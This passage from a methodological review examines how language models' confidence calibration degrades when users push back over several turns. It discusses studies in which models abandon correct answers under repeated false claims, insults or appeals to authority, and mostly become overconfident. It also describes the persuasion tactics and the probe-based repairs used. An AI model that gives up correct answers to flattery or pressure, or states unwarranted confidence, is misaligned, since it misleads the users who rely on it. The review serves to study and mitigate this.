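| Right answers lost, confidence up | 72% | 87% | +15 | 0.15 |
| Right answers lost, confidence down too little | 55% | 70% | +15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy unchanged, confidence down | 80% | 65% | −15 | 0.15 |

A model that gives up right answers has to get better at keeping them, while one that only grows more confident needs a better confidence estimate. In the last row the model has become underconfident, but ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

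Studies should therefore report accuracy and mean confidence at each turn alongside the ECE. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence equals the ECE formula without the absolute values, and it stays the same however the analyst groups the answers. But it can't replace the ECE, because the difference would be zero for a model that is 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest.

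The change in accuracy combines wrong answers corrected and right answers lost. If accuracy stays at 80 per cent over 1,000 questions, there may have been no flips or a hundred in each direction. Huang and Zhang found large differences between the two when a fairly confident user contradicted the model's answers to arithmetic problems. The pressure made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

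### Testing only the correct answers

Some persuasion studies keep only questions that the model first answered correctly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 questions that every model it tested got right on the first turn. This works for counting how often models abandon correct answers, but not for measuring calibration.

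If a model gives 1,000 answers at 80 per cent confidence and 800 are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher drops the 200 wrong answers, accuracy on the rest is 100 per cent, and the model looks 20 points underconfident before any pressure is applied. Suppose the model then switches to wrong answers on a fifth of those 800 under pressure, while its confidence stays at 80 per cent. It is still right on 640 of the 800, or 80 per cent, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But on all 1,000 answers, if pressure corrects none of the wrong ones, accuracy has fallen to 64 per cent and the model is 16 points overconfident.

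| Answers included | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 800 initially correct | 100% | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 0 | 64% | 0.16 |

The same filter can produce losses even when there is no persuader. Suppose the model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently on every attempt. In a fresh conversation, it will get about 640 of the 800 questions it first got right, losing about 160, as many as it lost under pressure in the example above. It will also get about 160 of the other 200 right, so its overall accuracy won't change, but a researcher who had dropped those 200 would see only the losses. A study that counts abandoned answers on a filtered set therefore also needs a neutral condition, in which the model is asked the same questions again without persuasion.

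### Conversations that stop at the first flip

Zhang and colleagues end each conversation when the model first changes its answer, because later turns would concern a different belief. That is reasonable, but the answers at turn 3 then come only from conversations in which the model kept its answer at turn 2.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It never changes 600 of them, and 560 of those are correct. The other 400 are shaky, and 240 of those are correct. At each turn, the model replaces half of the remaining shaky answers with wrong ones, whether or not the originals were correct. It states 80 per cent confidence throughout.

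| Turn | Answers if conversations stop at a flip | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy if all 1,000 continue | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80.0% | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 68.0% | +12.0 | 68.0% | +12.0 |
| 3 | 800 | 77.5% | +2.5 | 62.0% | +18.0 |
| 4 | 700 | 84.3% | −4.3 | 59.0% | +21.0 |
| 5 | 650 | 88.5% | −8.5 | 57.5% | +22.5 |

The last two columns assume that the model keeps its wrong answer after a flip. The persuader does more damage at every turn, yet by turn 4 the conversations still running make the model look underconfident. Researchers can avoid this survivor effect by running every conversation to the same length, or by carrying forward the final answer and confidence from each stopped conversation. The second method suits a persuader who would stop arguing after winning.

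### What fifteen answers can show

The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors in different groups can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero. Take a model that gives equal numbers of answers at 50, 70 and 90 per cent confidence and is right exactly that often in the long run. From the binomial distribution, its average ECE is:

| Number of answers | One group | Three groups | A separate group for each answer |
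|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.159 | 0.367 |
| 150 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.367 |
| 1,500 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.367 |

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) used fifteen questions per model to study repeated questions without an opponent. The last column doesn't shrink because each group still contains only one answer. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves a general version of this noise-floor result.

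*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the floor for a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps. With n answers, K groups of equal width and confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an average squared error of

$$\frac{K}{6n}\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\bigr)^{n}\Bigr)$$

For 15 answers in ten groups this is 0.088, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.30.

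*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Small samples can therefore hide part of the harm from persuasion. If a model gives 15 answers at 80 per cent confidence and its true accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the average measured ECE in a single group rises by only 0.12, from 0.08 to 0.20, while the true calibration error rises by 0.20.

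Using fewer groups reduces noise but hides real errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same wide group cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of answers over groups of equal width. They also propose adding groups as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from one group to the next. This rule assumes that more confident answers are at least as accurate as less confident ones, which may no longer be true after successful persuasion.

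With any grouping rule, a researcher can estimate the noise floor, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. They keep the model's confidences, draw each outcome at random with the stated probability, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. The researcher should choose the grouping rule before seeing the results and use the same rule in every condition.

### Turns from the same conversation

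Five turns on each of 1,000 questions yield 5,000 answers, but these contain much less information than answers to 5,000 separate questions, because a model that is right at turn 2 is usually right at turn 3. If each conversation has m turns and the correctness of any two answers in it has correlation ρ, the variance of the average accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.8 the factor is 4.2, so the 5,000 answers estimate accuracy about as precisely as 1,190 independent ones.

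Huang and Zhang resample whole questions to get accurate error bars. Applying this to conversations means drawing questions at random with replacement, including every turn from each one, and recalculating the result, then repeating the process thousands of times. Resampling single turns would make the error bars too narrow.

Pooling all turns into a single ECE can also hide miscalibration at individual turns. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is calibrated over all turns together, but the converse is false. Underconfidence at turn 1 can cancel overconfidence at turn 2, as in the earlier example of the chemistry and local history claims.

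### Fixed messages and adaptive persuaders

Zhang and colleagues test every model with the same eight prepared objections, which range from mild disagreement to insults. A difference between two models therefore can't come from one having faced a cleverer persuader. But the result is only an average over those eight messages and may understate how much an adaptive persuader can sway a model.

An adaptive persuader sends each model different messages, even if it tailors them only slightly. In the free-text tests by Gupta and colleagues, the program that wrote the objections received each model's first answer, so Llama and Qwen got different objections to the same questions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference between the two models. Researchers can still fix the persuader's model and instructions, the number of turns and attempts, and whether the persuader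 receives the confidence figure.

Researchers could measure how much adapting to the model's replies helps the persuader by replaying the persuader's messages in a new conversation on the same question, where the messages no longer respond to what the model writes. They would need to replay the failed conversations as well as the successful ones, because messages that worked partly by luck will do worse the second time.

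A persuader who also chooses the questions breaks the comparison in another way, because the conditions no longer contain the same ones. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch between two ways of using a model in a search. It calculates the ECE separately for each level of difficulty s, then averages the results with a common set of weights π_s:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^{\text{std}} = \sum_{s}\pi_s\,\mathrm{ECE}_s$$

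This corrects for a persuader who prefers hard questions but, like multicalibration, not for one who knows which answers are wrong.

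## Calibration turn by turn in persuasive conversations

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a model stays calibrated while a user argues with it. They tested three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters): Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The short factual questions came from TriviaQA (quiz questions), SciQ (school science) and Natural Questions, or NQ (questions that people typed into Google). An opening instruction limited every reply to a phrase of one to four words, so that each reply made a single claim that could be marked right or wrong.

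After the model's first answer, a program objects at each turn with one of eight messages picked at random, for up to five turns. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the messages to match strategies from persuasion research. They include the question "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree, and an insult calling the response stupid. Only one of the eight includes a different answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo made up these answers for TriviaQA and NQ, and those for SciQ came from the wrong multiple-choice options. None of the messages gives evidence. The conversation stops when the model changes its answer, so later turns include only conversations in which the model has kept its answer so far, which creates a survivor effect.

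The measure is the ordinary ECE, restricted to the answers given at turn T:

$$\mathrm{ECE@}T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_{T,k}|}{N_T}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_{T,k}) - \mathrm{conf}(B_{T,k})\,\bigr|$$

N_T is the number of conversations that reach turn T, and B_{T,k} is the set of answers at that turn whose confidence falls in the k-th equal-width bin.

### What one objection does

Every conversation reaches turn 2, so the comparison between the first two turns is free of the survivor effect. With sequence likelihood as the confidence measure, the ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and question set. The figures are percentage points at turn 1 and turn 2:

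| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43 → 26.41 | 7.32 → 21.56 | 24.12 → 34.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.10 → 33.38 | 12.09 → 24.16 | 34.11 → 49.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.20 → 15.46 | 15.02 → 21.08 | 22.43 → 26.15 |

Llama on TriviaQA is the clearest case of a model that was well calibrated on a random test set but lost that calibration after a single objection. Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment with five random seeds and report the best-calibrated result, so a typical run may have been worse calibrated.

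They repeated the comparison with verbal confidence, P(True), agreement across samples and Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts likelihood into a corrected confidence. Across the five measures and three question sets, the ECE rose by an average of 10.14 points for Llama, 9.60 for Qwen and 2.92 for Gemma. (The tabulated figures for Gemma average 3.01.) Averaged over models instead of measures, the ECE rose by almost 11 points for both sequence likelihood and verbal confidence, about 6 for both Platt scaling and P(True), and less than 4 for agreement across samples.

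The ECE fell in only three of the 45 cases, all of which had an ECE above 30 before any objection. On NQ, the ECE of Gemma's verbal confidence fell from 48.11 to 47.39 and that of its P(True) from 44.37 to 43.63, changes small enough to be noise. On SciQ, the ECE of Llama's agreement across samples fell from 32.98 to 30.10. But the ECE over all turns pooled together was 38.71, and a pooled ECE is never larger than that of the worst single turn, so at least one of turns 3 to 5 must have been worse than either of the first two.

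On TriviaQA, pooling hides most of the loss of calibration in Llama's sequence likelihood. The pooled ECE is 9.36, just over a third of the ECE at turn 2.

The new errors at turn 2 were mostly overconfidence, and Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Among the conversations in which its confidence increased, 23.7 per cent went from a right answer to a wrong one. In those cases, a user who trusted the new answer because confidence had risen would have been misled. The figure alone doesn't show that rising confidence is a worse sign than falling confidence, because that comparison also needs the percentage for conversations in which confidence fell.

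### Scoring the answer without the argument

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that says more about the cause than the main result does. They took the answers the models gave at later turns and computed their sequence likelihood again, this time as replies to the original question alone, with the rest of the conversation removed. The questions appear to come from TriviaQA, because the same comparison includes figures for MTCal, a repair described below, and these match its TriviaQA results for Llama and Qwen. (For Gemma they are one point higher.) The first column repeats the TriviaQA figures from above:

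| Model | Turn 2, with the conversation | Turn 1, question only | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.41 | 7.56 | 8.13 | 8.25 | 7.00 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.38 | 23.58 | 24.65 | 23.20 | 20.38 | 22.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.46 | 9.17 | 10.28 | 10.95 | 11.34 | 10.66 |

Every column after the first is scored on the question alone, with the conversation removed. Differences of about a point mean little. At turn 1 there is no conversation to remove, so this comparison should match the main one, but Llama's ECE is 7.56 here and 6.43 there.

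Second-turn accuracy is the same under both scorings because they use the same kind of answers from the same conversations. Many of Llama's right answers became wrong at turn 2. Confidence falls roughly in line with accuracy when the score excludes the argument, so the ECE stays near 8, but confidence stays too high when the score includes it. If all 26.41 points of ECE in the second case are overconfidence, including the conversation raises mean confidence by at least 18 points.

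This makes sense because sequence likelihood depends on all the text before the answer, and text that has already appeared is likely to appear again. By turn 2, that text includes the model's first answer and, in one message out of eight, the answer the user suggested. Repeating either one therefore tends to score high, whether or not it is true. Without the conversation, the score is closer to the probability that the model would give the answer unprompted, which is often low for an answer it gave only under pressure.

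*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, contains an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about 200 mathematics problems and answered them, then reasoned further and answered again with all its earlier work still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, although nobody had disagreed with it.

### How much of the damage is persuasion

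Given that result, some of Llama's 20-point rise might have appeared even if the user had simply asked for the answer again. The main experiment has no neutral follow-up to test this.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, supplies such a condition for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. The first answers were the same in every condition, and only the user's second message varied. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and all figures are in percentage points:

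| User's second message | Change in mean likelihood | Change in accuracy | Change in likelihood minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | +14 | −2.5 | +16.5 |
| Agrees and asks again | +14 | −3 | +17 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | +2 | −15 | +17 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | +9 | +25 | −16 |

On this measure, politely asking the model again harmed its calibration as much as arguing for a falsehood. Asking again barely changed the answers but raised the model's confidence in them. The misleading objection made the model lose 30 right answers out of 119, while its confidence stayed about the same.

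Tran's results should be treated with caution because they come from a single model and a small sample. The message that asks again also tells the model to keep its answer unless it is sure it was wrong, which encourages repetition. In Tran's less formal checks on four other models, likelihood rose after the same request in three but not in Mistral 7B. Still, persuasion should not be given credit for all of the rise in sequence likelihood that Zhang and colleagues found.

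The two studies' results also differ for verbal confidence and P(True). In both, Qwen's likelihood became less calibrated on TriviaQA after a misleading objection, and Tran reported that its ECE rose from 23.0 to 41.1. But the ECE of its verbal confidence rose from 43.58 to 58.23 in the larger study and fell from 49.7 to 37.5 in the smaller one. The model was underconfident in the smaller study. Before the objection, it stated 28 per cent confidence on average and 59 per cent of its answers were correct. Afterwards the figures were 10 and 44 per cent, so the gap widened from 31 points to 34. The calibration of P(True) worsened by about 7 points in one study and barely changed in the other.

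The ECE of verbal confidence fell even though this gap grew, because at turn 1 some groups of answers were overconfident and others underconfident, while at turn 2 almost all the error was underconfidence. Tran therefore doesn't count the lower ECE as an improvement.

After the misleading objection, Qwen's likelihood also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.630, while that of P(True) stayed near 0.86. One confidence measure may therefore still separate a persuaded model's right answers from its wrong ones when another has lost most of its ability to do so.

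### What removing the conversation can't repair

Scoring an answer without the conversation corrects the confidence but leaves the wrong answer in place. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether models would recover the right answer if the conversation were removed. They pressed models into adopting a false answer, then asked the question again with different versions of the history. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history and in 42 of 46 when the history contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgment.

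That history was harmful even without the pressure. In a related run, Dutta and colleagues deleted all the pressure but kept the original question and the model's own correct answer, and Llama was right in only 23 of the 46 cases. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the effect may be peculiar to Llama. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5 1.5B, which chose the right option in a clean context but, after pressure and an ordinary reset, agreed that McDonald's objectively makes the best burgers.

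Ignoring the conversation is also a problem when the user is right. In Tran's experiment, Qwen got 81 questions wrong, then adopted the correct answer on 65 of them when the user supplied it. A score based on the question alone would probably give many of those 65 answers low confidence, since the model had not produced them unaided. None of the eight messages in the main experiment is designed to supply a right answer, so the control could not reveal this problem.

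### A probe with a target for each turn

Zhang and colleagues built a repair, MTCal, that keeps the conversation as input and learns how far to trust the model at each turn. It is the trained probe from the earlier first-turn comparison, a network with two layers. It averages the language model's last-layer activations z_i over the M input tokens and turns the average into a confidence c:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i, \qquad c = W_2\,\phi(W_1\bar z + b_1) + b_2$$

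Training adjusts the weights W and b, φ is a fixed non-linear function, and the language model itself doesn't change.

The ECE can't serve directly as the training objective, because sorting answers into groups makes it jump instead of varying smoothly. MTCal instead sorts the training answers at each turn into groups by sequence likelihood and uses each group's accuracy as the target for every answer in it. The loss for conversation i is the mean squared distance from those targets over its turns:

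$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t \le T_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Acc}_{t,k} - c_{i,t}\bigr)^2$$

Here T_i is the length of conversation i, and k is the group containing its answer at turn t. Training minimises the average of this loss over all conversations.

Suppose 100 training answers at turn 1 have a likelihood above 0.9 and 90 are correct, while at turn 2 another 100 have a likelihood above 0.9 and only 60 are correct. MTCal learns to report 0.90 at turn 1 and 0.60 at turn 2. DCal, a variant that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison, groups answers without regard to turn. Its target would be 0.75 for all 200 answers, which is right on average but 15 points too low at turn 1 and 15 points too high at turn 2.

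The results follow this pattern. These are averages over the three models and three question sets, with the ECE in percentage points:

| Method | ECE@1 | ECE@2 | ECE, all turns pooled | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 17.3 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 0.253 |
| Platt scaling | 16.1 | 22.6 | 17.4 | |
| DCal | 8.5 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 0.207 |
| MTCal | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.194 |

With 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3 points, so MTCal has little room to improve on this measure.

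The Brier score improved much less from DCal to MTCal than the ECE at turn 2 did, possibly because of the training target. Right and wrong answers in the same group have the same target, so the loss doesn't reward the probe for telling them apart. A lookup table with one entry for each combination of turn and likelihood group would bring the training loss to zero. On SciQ, Gemma's verbal confidence had a worse pooled ECE than MTCal (16.39 against 3.84) but a better Brier score (0.107 against 0.122). If both scores cover the same answers, verbal confidence must have separated right from wrong answers better. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this separation directly.

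They credit part of MTCal's success to the conversation history, and compare it with Apricot, a method that trains a separate language model to predict accuracy from the question and answer alone. Over five turns on Llama, MTCal's ECE averages 4.9 and Apricot's 6.4. The difference is larger for Qwen (4.9 and 11.1) and Gemma (5.3 and 9.5). But the two methods differ in more than their access to the history, so training the same probe without the history would have given a cleaner comparison. For Llama at turn 2, dropping the conversation from the likelihood score lowers the ECE from 26.41 to 8.13 without any training, about three quarters of the way to MTCal's 2.31.

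One published conversation shows what the probe learned. Llama correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gives this answer a confidence of 0.65. The confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model repeats the answer through two objections. It drops to 0.44 when the model switches to Henry of Grosmont. The rise is reasonable in these data because answers the model keeps through several objections are more often correct. The targets for later turns therefore depend on the rule that ends a conversation at the first change of answer.

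### Using the confidence to choose the answer

ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence while the model is writing. For each of the five most probable next tokens y, it combines the model's probability with the probe's confidence:

$$s_t(y) = \lambda\,\hat p_t(y) + (1-\lambda)\,c_t(y), \qquad \lambda = 0.4$$

At the first turn, the method picks the token with the highest score. At later turns, it scores two lists of candidate tokens, one from the original question and one from the current conversation. If a token is on both lists, the method adds its two scores. Otherwise, the token keeps its single score.

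Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and each city is one token. From the question alone, Canberra has a probability of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.80, for a score of 0.76, while Sydney scores 0.26. After an objection, Sydney has a probability of 0.65 and a confidence of 0.50, for a score of 0.56, and Canberra's score falls to 0.48. Ordinary decoding would now choose Sydney. ConfChat adds each city's scores from both turns and keeps Canberra, which totals 1.24 to Sydney's 0.82.

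This made Llama's accuracy relatively stable from turn to turn and raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.30 per cent. It did better than both a prompt reminding the model to be wary of malicious users and confidence-aware response generation, which writes the confidence figures into the conversation.

The same arithmetic would also preserve a wrong first answer. If Llama had begun with Sydney and the user had corrected it, ConfChat would have kept Sydney, by a score of 1.24 to 0.82. A right answer that was not among the first five candidates would be at a greater disadvantage, because it could never receive two scores. Showing that ConfChat does more than keep first answers would require tests in which the user corrects a wrong answer. ConfChat is also slow, because it runs the probe on five candidates for every token.

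### New questions, the same eight messages

Zhang and colleagues trained MTCal on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ and NQ to see whether it works beyond its training data. It did only slightly worse than a probe trained on the same question set as the test, and much better than Platt scaling. They conclude that the probe detects the model's confidence in facts and not just the subject matter of its training questions.

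The transfer test used new questions but the same persuader. The appendix divides each question set into 800 questions for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, but it lists a single pool of eight messages and doesn't mention splitting it. With 800 training conversations, each message would appear about 100 times in the probe's training data at turn 2 alone. The test then uses the same messages, stopping rule and reply length.

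Other work gives reasons to doubt that a probe would work well in unfamiliar conversations. Tran trained a probe only on Qwen's first answers and tested it on new questions. After a misleading objection, its ECE rose from 11.8 to 26.0 and its AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that an activation pattern separating factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B could reverse during a conversation about consciousness. MTCal has the advantage of training on later turns, but only on those that these eight messages produce.

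The choice of message also makes a large difference to accuracy. Qwen got 59.5 per cent of Tran's 200 questions right at first. Its accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent when a templated objection named a wrong answer, to 30 per cent when the user only said the answer was wrong, and to 21.5 per cent when the user gave a wrong answer without an objection. A persuader who found the most damaging message could keep using it.

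Training on seven of the eight messages and testing on the eighth would be an easy first check. A fuller test would let the persuader write new messages after reading each reply, see the model's confidence, and continue after the model had changed its answer. In that last case, the conversations at turn 3 would include answers that had already changed, which MTCal's training data leave out.

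## Repeating a false claim

Only one of the eight objections in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues names a different answer. A persuader with a particular falsehood in mind can simply repeat it without new evidence. A calibrated model would have little reason to change its answer after the fourth assertion if it didn't after the first. Most research on this kind of repetition counts how often models change their answers. A few studies also record confidence but don't compare it with accuracy, so they don't measure calibration.

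### Repetition and three other appeals

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, devised the protocol that later studies adopted. They collected questions that GPT-4 could answer and had it write a false statement about each. When the question was which biblical character a whale swallowed, the false statement named Noah instead of Jonah. The conversation continues only if the model being tested first answers correctly. The user then says "I believe" followed by the false statement.

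The user sticks to one of four strategies for up to three more turns. In *repetition*, the user sends the same sentence again. In the *logical* appeal, the user adds invented facts and reasoning. In the *credibility* appeal, the user claims expertise, such as a lifetime spent on the Bible's original languages in the Noah example. In the *emotional* appeal, the user plays on feelings.

After each turn, Xu and colleagues ask the original question again, then remove that exchange from the conversation so that it can't influence later turns. They need this separate check because a model's reply may agree with the user while its answer to the question stays the same. ChatGPT did this in between a quarter and a half of conversations, depending on the question set. The conversation ends when the answer changes, and the main measure is the misinformed rate:

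$$\mathrm{MR@}n = \frac{\text{answers right at first and wrong by turn } n}{\text{answers right at first}}$$

This is a flip rate on initially correct answers, so it can't show calibration.

### How much the later repetitions add

Under pure repetition, the misinformed rate at turn 4 was 1.42 to 2.00 times the rate at turn 1 for GPT-4, and 1.44 to 1.68 times for ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues conclude that repeating a falsehood works better than stating it once. But the rate cannot fall from one turn to the next, because a conversation stops the first time the model changes its answer, so even a change that happened by chance still counts in later turns.

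GPT-4's results give some idea of how large that chance component could be. It had already answered every question in the set correctly, but when Xu and colleagues asked the questions again at a slightly more random setting, before any persuasion, it got 95.4 per cent right. The smallest loss they report after the first false assertion is 4.1 per cent. They included no neutral follow-up, so persuasion may explain little of a loss that size.

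The ratios also suggest that later assertions have less effect than the first. If the first assertion flips 20 of 100 right answers, and each repetition has the same 20 per cent chance of flipping each remaining answer, 59 will have flipped by turn 4, almost three times as many. A ratio of 1.5 means that only 30 have flipped. In all eight cases that Xu and colleagues report for the two models, the first assertion accounts for at least half of the losses. Repetition may lose its force, or the remaining answers may be ones that the model would have kept anyway, but the flip counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

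GPT-4 was nearly immune to repetition, so even its largest ratio is only a doubling of a small number. Across 20 comparisons of the strategies (five models on four question sets), the logical appeal was most effective in 15, the credibility appeal in five, and repetition in none. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first but said the Earth was flat after the user made the dispute a matter of personal trust. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

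Xu and colleagues also measured confidence by the probability of "yes" or "no" in two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Answers given with low confidence were easier to change. Among the answers that Llama 2 kept, confidence fell after one turn of misinformation. After four turns, there were more very low and more very high values. Since all of these answers are correct, the shift can't show whether calibration improved or got worse.

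### Six models on the same questions

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) rebuilt the protocol for six models, all released in 2024. Their yes/no questions come from BoolQ (general knowledge), PubMedQA (medical research) and LatentHatred, which asks whether a short text is implicitly hateful and so has less clear-cut right answers. They kept the 1,236 of the 1,786 questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 per cent probability. They used these questions to test all six models, although the questions were only known to be easy for GPT-4o.

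After each of up to four turns, Huang and colleagues asked the model the question separately and read its answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The user's messages presumably stayed in the model's context during this check. An appendix describes the check as free of the persuasion, but without those messages nothing would have changed the answer. Huang and colleagues used the probabilities only to determine the model's answer, though they could also have used them to measure its confidence.

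Robustness is 100 minus the misinformed rate at turn 4. These figures average the four appeals:

| Model | BoolQ | PubMedQA | LatentHatred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

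Llama 3.2-3B gave up nearly all its correct answers. Larger models were not always safer, since the small Qwen did better on average than the large Qwen, which is ten times its size. An appendix gives the large Qwen higher scores, but their average of 40.2 is still below the small Qwen's. Huang and colleagues didn't test frontier models and leave open whether the pattern would hold for them.

They plot the results for repetition alone but don't give the numbers. However, all four appeals open with the same bare false sentence, so the flips at turn 1 show the effect of a single assertion. They count these flips in 19,075 conversations, which appear to be those in which the models also had to state their confidence. The first false sentence flipped 42 per cent of the answers. Turn 2, which introduces the first real argument in three of the four appeals, flipped 34 per cent of the answers that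 had not yet flipped. Turns 3 and 4 flipped 10 and 6 per cent of those remaining at each turn.

Sixty-two per cent of all flips came before the user had repeated anything. The share was 82.5 per cent for Llama 3.2-3B but only 19.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, which made nearly half of its flips at turn 2. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding for GPT-4 that a claim without an argument has little effect on the stronger models.

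Huang and colleagues also report the average turn at which answers changed, which was 1.1 to 1.4 for Llama 3.2-3B and 3.2 to 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini. An average above 4 is possible only because conversations in which the answer never changed count as turn 6, so the average reflects both how late the model changed its answer and how often.

### Confidence after one false sentence

In these runs the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues group the figures by the turn at which the answer changed. Combining those averages with the counts gives the position after turn 1, before any survivor effect:

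| Model | Right answers lost at turn 1 | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Answers now wrong | Answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 4.43 | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 4.79 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 41% | 4.36 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 4.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 46% | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55% | 4.35 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.58 |
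| Llama 3.2-3B | 75% | 4.27 | 3.93 | 4.20 | 3.11 |

The last two columns give the mean confidence after turn 1 for each group of answers. Llama 3.3-70B lost more than half of its right answers and became slightly more confident. Llama 3.2-3B was much more confident in the answers it had just got wrong than in the few it still had right, so using its confidence to pick out errors would have been worse than chance. Only Qwen 2.5-72B became much less confident where it had gone wrong.

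This is as close as the study comes to measuring calibration, but a score of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability of 80 per cent, and the study leaves out answers that were wrong from the start. Confidence barely moved, and accuracy would probably still fall if those answers were included. On a yes/no question, the false claim is the same as the model's original mistake, so repeating it is unlikely to lead the model to correct itself.

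Huang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of confidence before each flip and suggest that it could serve as an early warning. Their figures support this for only some models. In conversations that flipped at turn 4, GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell from 4.34 to 3.87, and Qwen 2.5-72B's fell from 4.61 to 3.60. But in conversations that flipped at turn 2, Llama 3.3-70B's confidence rose from 4.50 to 4.76, while Llama 3.2-3B's fell from 4.06 to 3.13 after the first message, then rose to 4.65 with the wrong answer. In one published conversation, GPT-4o-mini answered that the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal with a confidence of 5, then that they aren't with a confidence of 4, and then that they aren't with a confidence of 5.

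### Asking for a confidence figure

Models usually gave in sooner when they stated a confidence. Huang and colleagues had expected this to make them firmer, as it seems to do with people. Averaged over six added tactics, such as polite wording or a system prompt giving the model low self-esteem, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. In the worst case without an added tactic, the robustness of Qwen 2.5-7B on LatentHatred fell from 61.1 to 4.9.

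The effect varied widely, though. Mistral 7B's robustness on BoolQ rose from 8.9 to 45.2. GPT-4o-mini's robustness hardly changed on the two factual sets until Huang and colleagues added tactics. A system prompt about confirmation bias then lowered it from 85.3 to 36.1 on BoolQ. Across models without added tactics, robustness fell in ten combinations and rose in eight, in some by less than a point.

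They offer several explanations, including that the extra task interferes with keeping the answer. Whatever the cause, asking a model to state its confidence can affect how often it changes its answer under pressure. A study that compares verbal confidence with token probabilities should therefore ask for stated confidence in both conditions or, better, obtain it in a separate copy of the conversation.

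### When repetition lowers uncertainty

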